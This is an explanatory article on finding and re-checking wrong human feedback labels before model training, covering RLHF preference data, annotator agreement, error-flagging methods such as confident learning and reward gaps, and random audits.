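# Verifying human feedback before training: which labels to re-check, and whom to ask

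## What is being checked: labels, comparisons and their errors

In machine learning, human feedback consists of judgements that people supply for a model to learn from. These people are called annotators, and they may be paid crowd workers, specialists, or ordinary users who click on the better of two replies. An annotator's recorded answer on one item is a label. Some labels are wrong, and the share of wrong labels in a set is its noise rate. Verifying feedback means looking for doubtful labels before training starts and checking them by asking the same annotator again, asking others, or comparing them with answers that experts have already settled. Each check takes money or time, and few projects can check everything, so developers have to decide which labels to re-check and whom to ask.

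Labels take three common forms. A class label puts an item in a category (this message is spam, this reply is a refusal). A rating scores a single response on a scale. A preference comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator prefers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) note in *Peering Through Preferences* that ratings show how good a response is, but people struggle to give them for a complex request such as a poem in Shakespeare's style. Comparisons are easier to give but don't show how much better the preferred response is. When people gave both for the same 500 pairs of responses, the ratings implied a different order from the comparison in 58% of cases, including those where only one of the two was a tie.

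### From a comparison to a language model

The standard route from comparisons to a finished model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, set out in three steps. A language model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and annotators pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every response a score that fits these choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that annotators prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

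P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by 2 points has a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the developers train the language model itself to write responses that earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Annotators take no part in that step, so they can't notice when a high score comes from bad labels.

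The formula also shows the effect of one wrong label. Suppose that A really is better and that the reward model already scores it 2 points higher. A correct label widens the gap only slightly, in proportion to the 12% chance the model gave B. A label that wrongly favours B narrows the gap in proportion to 88%, about seven times as much. Correct labels on similar pairs counteract this. If one in five such labels is wrong at random, the gap settles near 1.4 points, where the model gives A an 80% chance and still ranks it higher. Errors in a consistent direction do more harm. If annotators regularly favour the more confident response whether or not it is right, the reward model learns to score confidence highly.

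### Kinds of error

A slip is an error that the annotator would probably not repeat on a second try. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely slip in PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries. An annotator twice scored a reply that repeated the prompt word for word, once at 47 out of 100 and once at 1. A 1 is reasonable for such a reply, so the 47 suggests that the annotator read it carelessly.

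A persistent error recurs when the same person labels the example again, because it stems from a misunderstanding, a missing skill or a fixed habit. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared crowd workers' error reports with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowd workers missed factual mistakes, especially when the response sounded assertive. Asking the same workers again would hardly help, and a vote among them might not either, since many of them tend to miss the same mistakes.

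In other cases the problem is an ambiguous item, one for which more than one answer is defensible. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks what else there is to do in San Diego. One response suggests Legoland and the zoo, the other suggests shopping and craft beer, and an annotator cannot tell from the conversation which the user would enjoy.

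An annotator may also have no real opinion and answer only because an answer is required, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. One person in PRISM rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues collected 44 cases in which an annotator had scored identical content at least 15 points apart, and they classed 25 of them as non-attitudes. Another 14 were preferences the annotator seemed to have formed on the spot, such as two different scores for a neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model. The researchers looked only at ratings already known to be unstable and classified them by their own reading, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in feedback generally.

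The last kind of error is the dishonest answer, in which the annotator knowingly records something other than their own judgement, such as random clicks for pay or a chatbot's verdict passed off as a human one. Figures on this are scarce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) dropped 151 of 972 judgements, or 16%, but that count combines failed attention checks and abnormal behaviour with incomplete response pairs.

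### An audit of Anthropic's HH dataset

Yeh and colleagues drew 160 items from HH ("helpful and harmless"), a widely used set of preference comparisons that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. Half came from its helpful part and half from its harmless part. Three members of their laboratory relabelled every item. The original annotators had to choose one response, but the new ones could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". On 25% of the items, at least two of the three preferred the response that the original annotator had rejected. On another 25%, at least two found both responses bad.

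The three also wrote down their reasons, from which the researchers derived six sources of unreliability. The researchers then counted these sources separately for items where the three disagreed and items where they agreed that both responses were bad.

| Source of unreliability | Items with low agreement | "Both are bad" items |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 2% | 0% |
| Highly subjective question, or missing context | 28% | 0% |
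| Different criteria (a quick answer or a clarifying question) | 29% | 25% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 0% | 39% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses | 4% | 36% |

Most of the plain errors in HH should be among the 25% of reversed items, which the table leaves out, because three careful people tend to agree on obvious mistakes. The 2% is therefore not the rate of plain errors. In one reversed item, a user wants date ideas other than board games. The original annotator chose a response that went on about board games and rejected one that proposed dancing, a hike or cooking together. Some reversals may not be corrections, though, because the re-labellers came from a single laboratory and agreed only moderately among themselves. The sample was also just 160 items, so the true share of reversals could be anywhere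 from about 18% to 32%.

The "both are bad" items pose a different problem, because an annotator who must pick one response has no sound basis for the choice. In one of them, a user asks for help robbing a neighbour's house, and both responses give advice. Asking a second annotator to choose between the same two responses only yields another arbitrary pick. The remedy is to add an option to reject both responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gave annotators the option "neither response is valid" and dropped every item on which even one annotator used it.

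### How often annotators agree

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same answer to the same item. It differs from self-consistency, how often one annotator gives the same answer on two occasions, which came to 68.0% over 75 comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Raw percentages flatter the annotators, because two people who toss coins over two options agree half the time. Researchers therefore also report kappa, which takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

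κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared long AI-written research reports. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.428 if chance agreement is 50%, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. The pairs were deliberately hard, because the researchers kept only the two best reports for each question. Kappa was 0.503 in law and regulation and 0.348 in the arts.

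Yan and colleagues compared the judgements of two groups on 209 items. The expert group consisted of highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training, and the external group consisted of members of the public. Each group marked the first response as better, the same or worse. The groups agreed on 70% of the items and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, about nine items. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other saw a tie, so most of their disagreements were about whether there was a difference worth recording. When the researchers counted only better-or-worse judgements, agreement rose to 77% and opposite verdicts rose to 6.5%.

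Annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 response pairs, again with ties allowed. Bansal and colleagues found lower agreement in 2023, when a fourth annotator matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time over 500 comparisons, with half a point if only one side chose a tie. The tasks, models and tie rules differ, so these numbers do not show a trend.

Published datasets often have much higher agreement values. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons; this measure penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They calculated it after filtering the data. Three to five annotators judged each item, and the researchers kept the three closest answers, or discarded the item if even those were too far apart. They attribute the high agreement partly to strict recruitment and quality control, but the filter necessarily removes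 disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept all annotations and measured weighted kappas of 0.268 for the preference dataset MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what data was removed before it was calculated.

### Why disagreement is not the same as error

Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagreed in those two datasets. Annotators preferred opposite responses on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and found ten causes of disagreement. Length was the most common, at 38% and 44% of the examined cases respectively. Formatting, taste, level of difficulty and vague prompts also came up often, and errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. These shares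 are approximate, because one case can have several causes and the researchers agreed only moderately on which applied. It is still fairly clear that most of these annotators wanted different things, and that a majority vote would have recorded the minority as mistaken.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the standard preference formula used in reward models assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides disagreement into that which comes from the data, from the task design and from the annotators themselves. It also distinguishes systematic from random variation, since a model could learn only the systematic kind.

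Agreement does not prove that a label is right, since the crowd workers who trusted assertive responses could all agree and still be wrong.

A second person can correct an annotator's label only if the question has a correct answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes mathematics and programming tasks, which usually have one, from open-ended requests, which rarely have a single right response. An expert can overrule a crowd worker on which of two proofs is valid, because the answer doesn't depend on who gives it. But when annotators are asked which of two poems they like better, a second person's disagreement doesn't show that the first label is wrong, since each person is reporting their own taste. The first label may still be wrong because the annotator misclicked, lied or had no preference, but the evidence for that has to come from the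 same annotator.

Many real tasks fall in between, and written instructions can move them either way. Wang and colleagues told annotators of multilingual items to penalise any response in the wrong language, which created a right answer by rule. Loose instructions have the opposite effect. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own reading consistently and give the same answer when asked again, so the developer has to fix the instructions.

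### The verification loop

Verification starts when a system flags a label as suspicious. Somebody then re-checks it. One way is re-labelling, which means collecting another label for the same item, from the same annotator or a different one. The alternative is trusted data, meaning items whose correct answers the developer knows with high confidence, usually from experts. A developer can mix trusted items into an annotator's work as gold questions, without telling the annotator which they are. Gold questions measure the annotator's accuracy, which helps the developer judge how reliable all their other labels are.

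After the re-check, the developer keeps the label if the doubt proves unfounded, corrects it if the evidence for another answer is strong, softens it if opinion is really split, or discards it if the item has no usable answer, such as a pair of equally harmful responses. Softening replaces "A is better" with, say, "A is better with probability 0.7". Training then pushes the reward model toward a gap of about 0.85 points between the two scores instead of an ever wider one. The developer also uses what the re-check reveals about an annotator or a type of item to decide which labels to flag next.

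Some projects re-check every annotation instead of flagging some for review. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a contractor put each annotation through at least two human reviews, and agreement on helpfulness ratings (weighted kappa) rose from 0.465 to 0.706. This approach is thorough but expensive, and higher agreement does not by itself prove higher accuracy.

Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons that each have a correct answer, such as pairs of solutions to mathematics problems where exactly one is right, and gets 200 wrong, a noise rate of 20%. Nobody knows which 200 are wrong, or how many of them are slips and how many are persistent errors. Re-checking 100 labels at random would find about 20 wrong ones. If a second annotator labelled all 1,000 pairs with the same error rate, and erred independently of the first, the two would agree on 680 pairs, close to the roughly 70% agreement that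 researchers measure on real preference data. Of the 320 disagreements, half would come from the first annotator's errors and half from the second's. Both annotators would be wrong on 40 of the pairs they agreed on, so comparing their labels would not reveal those errors.

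## How a system decides that a label is suspicious

Flagging is useful only if flagged labels are wrong more often than labels picked at random. In the example of 1,000 comparisons with 200 wrong labels, re-checking 100 labels at random would find about 20 errors. Suppose a system instead flags the 100 most suspicious labels, and 50 of them are wrong. Precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, is then 50%. Recall, the share of all wrong labels that the system flagged, is 50 out of 200, or 25%. The developer finds two and a half times as many errors for the same effort, but 150 remain among the 900 labels that nobody re-checked.

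The noise rate limits this gain. With 20% of labels wrong, even a perfect system finds only five times as many errors per re-check as random selection. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), human reviewers found annotation errors in about 42% of the items in two small collections of sentences translated into formal logic. Perfect flagging there would find only 2.4 times as many errors per re-check as random selection.

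Most tests compare the recorded label with a prediction of what it should have been. The tests differ in where the prediction comes from, and so in what the developer must already have.

### The margin test

The margin test needs the recorded label and a classifier, which is a model that gives each possible class a probability. Teso and Vergari (2022), in *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs*, give the usual formula:

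margin = highest class probability − probability of the annotator's label

If the classifier gives class A a probability of 0.9 and class B 0.1, and the annotator recorded B, the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the annotator had recorded A, the margin would be 0. The system flags every label whose margin exceeds a threshold that the developer sets. The formula comes from skeptical learning, a family of systems that query doubtful labels while annotators are still labeling.

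To find errors, a system needs items with a high margin, where the classifier is confident in one class and the annotator recorded another. When the classifier gives A and B 0.5 each, it is as unsure as it can be, and the margin is 0 whichever class the annotator recorded. Active learning, the practice of choosing which new items to have labelled, often favours such uncertain items.

The threshold is meaningful only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that predictions made with a probability of 0.9 come true about nine times in ten. Teso and Vergari cite repeated findings that deep neural networks are not well calibrated. An overconfident classifier produces large margins for many correct labels, which makes them look suspicious. The calculation also takes much more computation when an item carries several linked labels, because the system has to find the most probable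 combination of labels, and twenty yes-or-no tags allow about a million combinations.

### Confident learning

A classifier that trained on a wrong label may have memorised it, and the margin for that label is then close to 0. Confident learning, which *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced, uses only predictions from classifiers that never saw the label in question. It also replaces the single threshold with one for each class. The developer needs a dataset large enough to split and a classifier to retrain on parts of it. The method has four steps:

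1. Split the data into four parts, train the classifier on three of them and predict the labels of the fourth. Repeat this until every item has such an out-of-sample prediction. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023), which restates the method, warns that the probabilities would otherwise be overconfident.
2. For each class, take the items that annotators put in it and average the probability the classifier gives that class. This average is the threshold for the class.
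3. For each item, find the class whose probability reaches its threshold (the most probable one, if there are several). If this is not the recorded class, the label is probably wrong.
4. Count the items for every combination of recorded class and probable true class. The counts give an estimate of the noise rate and show which classes annotators confuse.

Suppose annotators label messages safe or unsafe, and a classifier estimates the probability of each label. Messages labeled safe get an average probability of 0.9 for safe, while messages labeled unsafe get only 0.6 for unsafe, because unsafe messages are more varied. The system uses these averages as thresholds. It flags a message labeled safe that has a probability of 0.65 for unsafe, because 0.65 is above 0.6, but it does not flag a message labeled unsafe that has a probability of 0.65 for safe, because 0.65 is below 0.9. A rule that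 flagged every label other than the classifier's top choice would have flagged both.

The method checks only whether a probability clears a threshold, so it tolerates somewhat inaccurate probabilities. If the classifier spreads its probability evenly across the classes, the item clears no threshold and the method leaves it out of the count. This helps keep nonsense items that belong in no class from distorting the estimate.

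Some projects have too few labels to split. Kapugama (2025), in *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning*, worked with about 21 labels at a time, each recording whether a faulty program had passed or failed a test. The system removes one label, adds a slightly altered copy of the test labelled by the current classifier, retrains, and uses the new classifier to predict the removed label. It does this 20 times and treats the label as suspicious if more than 15 of the predictions contradict it. A second classifier, trained only on the unsuspicious tests, then narrows down which labels to re-check. In simulations on 552 programs, the procedure identified wrong labels with more than 67% accuracy for most programs. Accuracy would probably be lower with real people, since the simulated human answered every re-check correctly.

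### Comparison with similar items

A neighbour-based test checks whether an item's label agrees with the labels of similar items, so it needs a way to measure similarity but no classifier. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a ready-made language model to turn each comment or conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning. The system then finds each item's nearest neighbours, counts their labels, and scores the item by the cosine similarity between its own label and theirs. If a conversation is labelled "safe" but eight of its ten neighbours are labelled "unsafe", its score is 0.24, compared with 0.97 if it had been labelled "unsafe".

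The system then has to decide how many of the lowest-scoring labels to flag. Zhu and colleagues assume that an item and its closest neighbours truly belong to the same class. If annotators made no errors, the labels in such a group would always match. The system can therefore use the frequency of mixed groups, such as one "safe" and two "unsafe", to estimate how often annotators mistake each class for the other. If it estimates that 8% of the "safe" labels are wrong, it flags the 8% of "safe" labels with the lowest scores.

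Across 11 datasets for training harmless language models, the system flagged 6.16% of labels on average. It sensibly flagged one exchange that an annotator had marked unsafe, in which a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books and the assistant replies that this can't be done legally. People did not check all of the flags, so 6.16% is only an estimate of the share of wrong labels. The highest figure was 15.11%, for Anthropic's harmlessness data, but many of those "errors" come from how Zhu and colleagues converted the data, not from the original annotators. The annotators had only said which of two conversations was more harmless. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled the preferred conversation "harmless", even when both were harmful.

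The assumption that neighbouring examples should have the same label can also fail. A request for hacking instructions followed by a refusal shares most of its words with the same request followed by the instructions, but only the first exchange is safe.

### The reward gap

For preference comparisons, the counterpart of the margin is the reward gap, which is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. If the gap is positive, the reward model ranks the two responses as the annotator did. A strongly negative gap is a reason to flag the label. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of −2.2 gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 10%, which corresponds to the margin of 0.8 above. Because a comparison has only two answers, the reward gap and the margin always put contradicted labels in the same order.

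The scores should come from a reward model that was not trained on the comparison being checked. Training raises the score of every response that an annotator chose, including those chosen by mistake, which makes wrong labels harder to detect. To avoid this, a developer can train several reward models on different parts of the data, as in confident learning, and score each comparison with a model that was not trained on it.

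A gap near zero is weak evidence about whether the annotator made a mistake. The two responses may be equally good, equally bad (like many pairs in the HH audit), or of a kind that was rare in the reward model's training data, and the gap can't distinguish these cases. Low scores for both responses are also weak evidence, because the formula depends only on the difference between scores and training doesn't fix their overall level for a given prompt.

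Most of the measurements below concern class labels. Precision is probably lower for preference comparisons, because even careful annotators agree on them only about 70% of the time and many contradicted choices will be honest differences of opinion.

### Active label cleaning

The tests so far rank labels by how likely they are to be wrong, and ignore that some errors take more new labels to settle than others. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that accounts for this difference. It was designed with medical images in mind, where each new label takes up a specialist's time. The system sends the highest-ranked item to one annotator after another until one class has more votes than any other. If the recorded label is plainly wrong, two new labels are usually enough, but on an ambiguous image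 the votes may stay tied for a long time. To get as many correct labels as possible from a fixed number of new ones, the system should therefore rank clear errors first, ambiguous items next and correct labels last.

The priority score subtracts a measure of ambiguity from a measure of likely error. For an item with one recorded label it is:

priority = −log p(recorded label) − H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over all classes c

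The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the classifier gives the recorded label a low probability. The second, the entropy, is large when the classifier spreads its probability over several classes. Entropy is also the average value that the first term would take if the classifier's probabilities were exactly right. The score therefore measures how much more surprising the recorded label is than the difficulty of the item would explain. The following cases use natural logarithms, and the recorded label is B in all but the last:

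| Classifier's probabilities | Recorded label | Margin | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.90, B 0.05, C 0.05 | B | 0.85 | 3.00 | 0.39 | 2.60 |
| A 0.475, B 0.05, C 0.475 | B | 0.425 | 3.00 | 0.86 | 2.14 |
| A 0.90, B 0.10 | B | 0.80 | 2.30 | 0.33 | 1.98 |
| A 0.60, B 0.40 | B | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| A 0.90, B 0.10 | A | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | −0.22 |

B is equally improbable in the top two rows, but the priority is higher where the classifier has a single clear alternative, because annotators should agree on A quickly. With only two classes, subtracting the entropy changes the priorities of the labels that the classifier contradicts but not their order. Bernhardt and colleagues found that the entropy term had less effect on two-class X-ray data, and suspected that having only two classes was the reason. On photographs in ten classes, the term raised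 the final share of correct labels only slightly, from 91.02% to 91.85%.

#### The simulations

Bernhardt and colleagues tested the method on two image collections. CIFAR10H has 10,000 small photographs with about 51 crowd labels each, so the researchers knew how often people chose each label for a picture. When the system asked for a new label, the simulation drew one at random according to those frequencies, so hard pictures produced conflicting answers, as they would with real people. The other collection, NoisyCXR, has 26,684 chest X-rays. Most of its wrong labels came from a program that had extracted diagnoses from medical records, and the researchers added some more. A panel of radiologists had supplied the correct labels.

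The researchers started with photograph labels that were 15% wrong and X-ray labels that were 12.7% wrong, and counted how many new labels it took to make 90% of each dataset correct. Random selection needed 2.5 times as many new labels as ranking by a plain classifier on the photographs, and 3 times as many on the X-rays. They put the largest reduction in any realistic setting at a factor of four. Both datasets started close to 90% correct, so these results describe the early part of the work, when the obvious errors are still there to find. With the same number of new labels, an ordinary active-learning score corrected clearly fewer errors, because it prioritises items near the border between two classes.

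The score depends heavily on the classifier behind it. A plain classifier trained on all the labels repeated the wrong label on 45.5% of the mislabelled photographs. In co-teaching, two networks train together, and each picks the other's training examples from those that fit what it has learned so far, so odd labels tend to drop out. A self-supervised model learns to represent images without any labels, and a simple classifier trained on those representations has little room to memorise individual mistakes. The table shows what would happen if the system flagged every label that the classifier contradicts. The precision figures follow from the researchers' results and the 15% noise rate.

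| Classifier | Recall (wrong labels flagged) | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54.5% | 7.6% | 56% |
| Co-teaching | 73.2% | 11.6% | 53% |
| Self-supervised | 87.4% | 14.6% | 51% |

All three would send annotators about one correct label for every wrong one, but the self-supervised model would miss far fewer errors. Precision is much higher at the top of the ranking. In a further experiment, 40% of the labels in a 50,000-image test set were wrong, and the system re-labelled only the top-ranked tenth. Of the selected labels, 97.5% were wrong when the errors were random and 86.8% when they depended on the content of the image. Recall was only 22% to 24%, because a tenth of the images can contain at most a quarter of the errors when 40% of the labels are wrong.

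These simulations assume that most people label each image correctly and that annotators err independently. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits*, compared model-based and random selection using labels from real annotators. Five medical students had marked immune deposits in microscope images of kidney tissue, and three senior pathologists supplied the corrections. When the researchers chose the images on which the students' marks and two models' predictions differed most, the whole procedure cost 26.7% as much as full annotation by pathologists, compared with 31.7% when they chose images at random. This saving of about a sixth is much smaller than in the simulations, partly because both versions shared a later step in which models sorted the remaining marks and sent only the doubtful ones to pathologists. To calculate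 these costs, the researchers assumed that a pathologist's label costs ten times as much as a student's.

### Language models as flaggers

A large language model can judge an item without having trained on the labels under review. The developer needs only the item, the instructions and some measure of the model's confidence.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used four language models, with four prompts each, to predict whether one text is factually consistent with another. For each item, they averaged the probabilities that the models gave to the two answers and compared the more probable answer with the original label. In one example, the source text calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and an annotator had marked the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it. The models gave "consistent" an average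 probability of 0.98, and the experts also judged the statement consistent.

Two of the researchers acted as experts and re-labelled every item where the models contradicted the original label, without seeing either label. In samples from four datasets, they confirmed 84 (46%) of the 182 errors that the models flagged. They confirmed more than two-thirds of the errors flagged with confidence above 95%. The judgements were hard, since the two experts agreed on only 75.7% of the items before discussing their differences.

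Li, Sree and Ringenberg (2025), in *Assessing Crowdsourced Annotations with LLMs*, had GPT-4 evaluate 113 crowd labels for events in Wikipedia sentences. Human evaluators in an earlier project had disputed 27 of them. GPT-4 disputed 26, including 12 of those 27, for a precision of 46% and a recall of 44%. The researchers attributed six of its other 14 disputes to their prompt, which left out the definitions of the event types. In one of the six, GPT-4 rejected "placing" as a label for the word "district", although the annotators' guidelines allowed it for anything with a fixed location. GPT-4 was probably right in another of the 14, where the crowd had labelled "prevailed", said of a battalion in battle, as an act of convincing somebody, and the evaluators had accepted the label.

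*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) checks mathematical statements that an AI system has translated into a formal language. One of its checks is numerical and tests a translation by calculation. In one dataset, this check flagged 41 statements labeled "correct", and experts found defects in all of them. A language model that compared meanings had missed many of these defects.

| Source | Task | Flags | Errors that experts or evaluators confirmed |
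|---|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | Summaries | 63 | 27 (43%) |
| Nahum and colleagues | Dialogue | 55 | 34 (62%) |
| Nahum and colleagues | Fact verification | 28 | 13 (46%) |
| Nahum and colleagues | Paraphrases | 36 | 10 (28%) |
| Li and colleagues | Event labels | 26 | 12 (46%) |
| *Beyond LLM Judge*, numerical check | Formal mathematics, Beyond Compilation dataset | 41 | 41 (100%) |
| *Beyond LLM Judge*, numerical check | Formal mathematics, RLM25 dataset | 12 | 8 (67%) |

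A flag from one of the language models in the table was about as likely to be wrong as right unless the model's confidence was very high. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. At a precision of 50%, a person has to check each flag, because acting on the flags automatically would gain nothing. In the running example, each comparison has only two possible answers, so reversing all 100 flagged labels would correct 50 and spoil 50, and the dataset would still contain 200 errors.

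*LAMUS* (2026) applied this method to sentences from Texas criminal cases. A GPT model flagged a sentence if it predicted a different label or assigned enough confidence to an alternative. The researchers then re-read each flagged sentence in its full legal context. They report that the number of mislabelled sentences fell by nearly one-fifth, which would leave about four-fifths of the errors in place.

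### When the model repeats the error

Wrong labels that are scattered at random are fairly easy to find. If annotators overlook one spam message in ten, a classifier is trained on nine correct labels for every wrong one among similar messages, so its prediction contradicts the wrong label. But if annotators regularly mark a certain type of newsletter as spam, every similar newsletter has the same wrong label. The classifier then predicts spam with high confidence, the margin is 0, and the nearest neighbours have the same label. Out-of-sample predictions don't help, because the rest of the data contains the same mistake.

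*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a collection of 400,000 scanned documents for which nobody had defined the boundaries between categories. As a result, the same kinds of labeling errors were frequent in the training, validation and test data. Models trained on these labels learned the wrong convention, and confident learning gave high confidence to the erroneous labels. The paper concludes that only human review could establish the error rate.

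The pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports the AUC, the chance that a random wrong label looks more suspicious than a random correct one. On photographs in ten classes with artificial, random errors, the AUC was 0.995 whether 20% or 60% of the labels were wrong. With labels from real people, it was between 0.958 and 0.972 in one collection and 0.900 in another. At 0.900, a correct label looks more suspicious than a wrong one in about one pairing in ten, compared with one in 200 for the artificial errors. Tests with artificial errors therefore make a flagging method look better than it will be on human feedback.

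Wrong labels disrupt detection more easily in small datasets. Kapugama's detection accuracy fell as the share of wrong labels rose, because a classifier trained on about 20 examples can easily learn a few errors as a rule. In large datasets, detection starts to get worse when wrong labels outnumber correct ones within a class. Bernhardt and colleagues found that their ranking got worse at that point for animals that people often confuse, such as cats and dogs, and they note that random selection can then work better.

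A language model can check labels without being trained on them, but it can still share the annotators' mistakes. GPT-4 accepted 15 of the 27 labels that Li and colleagues' human evaluators disputed. Nahum and colleagues point out that a model may have seen a public dataset in training and may reproduce that dataset's errors. They also cite evidence that crowd workers increasingly rely on language models. If an annotator pasted in a chatbot's answer, a similar chatbot is unlikely to flag it.

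The best protection is to combine tests with different weaknesses. *Beyond LLM Judge* used a numerical check that found defects a reading of the text had missed. Bernhardt and colleagues likewise suggest ranking labels with several models of different designs. Neither approach helps if all the models learned from the same wrong instructions.

### Hard items and minority judgements

Correct labels can also look wrong. In one of Bernhardt and colleagues' X-rays, the classifier mistook lung nodules for signs of pneumonia and flagged a correct label. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) reports the same problem with handwriting. The system flags a transcription if it differs too much from a recognition model's output for the image, and human reviewers check the 50 most suspicious cases in each set. The transcriptions that reviewers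 did not confirm as errors were valid, but the handwriting was hard to read. Deleting flagged items without checking them would remove the most useful examples for training a recognition model.

In preference data, annotators who sincerely hold a minority view look much like careless ones. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a detailed answer to a question and 30% prefer a short one. A well-calibrated model gives the detailed answer a probability of 0.7, so each minority label has a margin of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and each majority label has a margin of 0. With a threshold of 0.3, the system flags all of the minority labels and no others. If the developer then changes them to match the majority, the data will show a unanimous preference for detail. The next model will give the short answer an even lower probability, which will increase the margin of any minority labels that remain.

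A higher threshold avoids flagging most such labels, but it also misses errors on questions where the model is rightly unsure. Looking at who gave the flagged labels helps more. When one annotator's flagged labels all favour the same kind of answer, such as shorter ones, a stable preference or a misreading of the instructions is more likely than a series of slips. The margin doesn't show whether the cause is a preference or a misreading, so the annotator has to be asked.

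### Random audits

Re-checking only the flagged labels measures a system's precision but not its recall. In the running example, the developer learns that 50 of the 100 flagged labels were wrong, but not whether the other 900 contain 10 errors or 300. Nahum and colleagues' study has the same limitation, because the experts re-labelled only items on which the models contradicted the original label. Errors that the models shared with the annotators stayed in the data, so the noise rates it reports for its samples, from 6% to 21%, are more likely too low than too high.

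To estimate how many errors the flags missed, the developer also re-checks a random sample of the unflagged labels. In the example, 150 of these 900 are wrong, so a sample of 100 should contain about 17 errors. From 17 errors the developer would estimate that about 153 wrong labels remain, which makes roughly 203 in total and puts recall at about 25%. This estimate is rough, but it is enough to show that the flags missed most of the errors. With a sample of this size, the true number of remaining errors could plausibly lie between 90 and 220, and recall between about 19% and 36%.

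The audit costs as much as the flagged batch and corrects only a third as many labels, but it finds errors that the flagging model misses. If most of the 17 errors involve long, confident answers with factual mistakes, the annotators and the model probably both tend to overrate such answers, and the developer can re-check that whole group. The corrected labels also give the next version of the model examples on which the old one was confidently wrong, which a developer can't collect by re-checking only flagged labels.

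Re-checkers should receive flagged and random items in one shuffled batch, without the original labels. Someone who knows a label was flagged may be more likely to overturn it, which would make the flags look more precise than they are.

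## Asking the same annotator again

The original annotator is often the easiest person to ask about a suspicious label. They already know the task, and only they can answer some questions, such as where they were at noon or which of two replies they would rather have received. Asking again can expose careless mistakes, because people seldom make the same one twice, but it can't expose errors the annotator makes consistently.

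### What a second answer reveals

In the running example, an annotator labelled 1,000 comparisons and got 200 wrong. Suppose that 100 of these are persistent errors and the other 100 are slips, scattered over the remaining 900 comparisons at a rate of about one in nine. The system flags 100 labels, of which 25 are slips, 25 are persistent errors and 50 are correct. The annotator judges these 100 comparisons again without seeing the first answers, and slips at the same rate as before.

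| First label | Number | Same answer again | Different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| Slip | 25 | 3 | 22 |
| Persistent error | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 28 |

A changed answer is fairly strong evidence against the first label, which was wrong in 22 of the 28 cases. A repeated answer is weak evidence in its favour, since 28 of the 72 repeated labels (39%) are wrong, compared with 50% of all labels before the re-check. If the developer always records the second answer, errors in the batch fall from 50 to 34. A third answer on the 28 changed items would be right eight times out of nine, reducing the errors among them from 6 to about 3.

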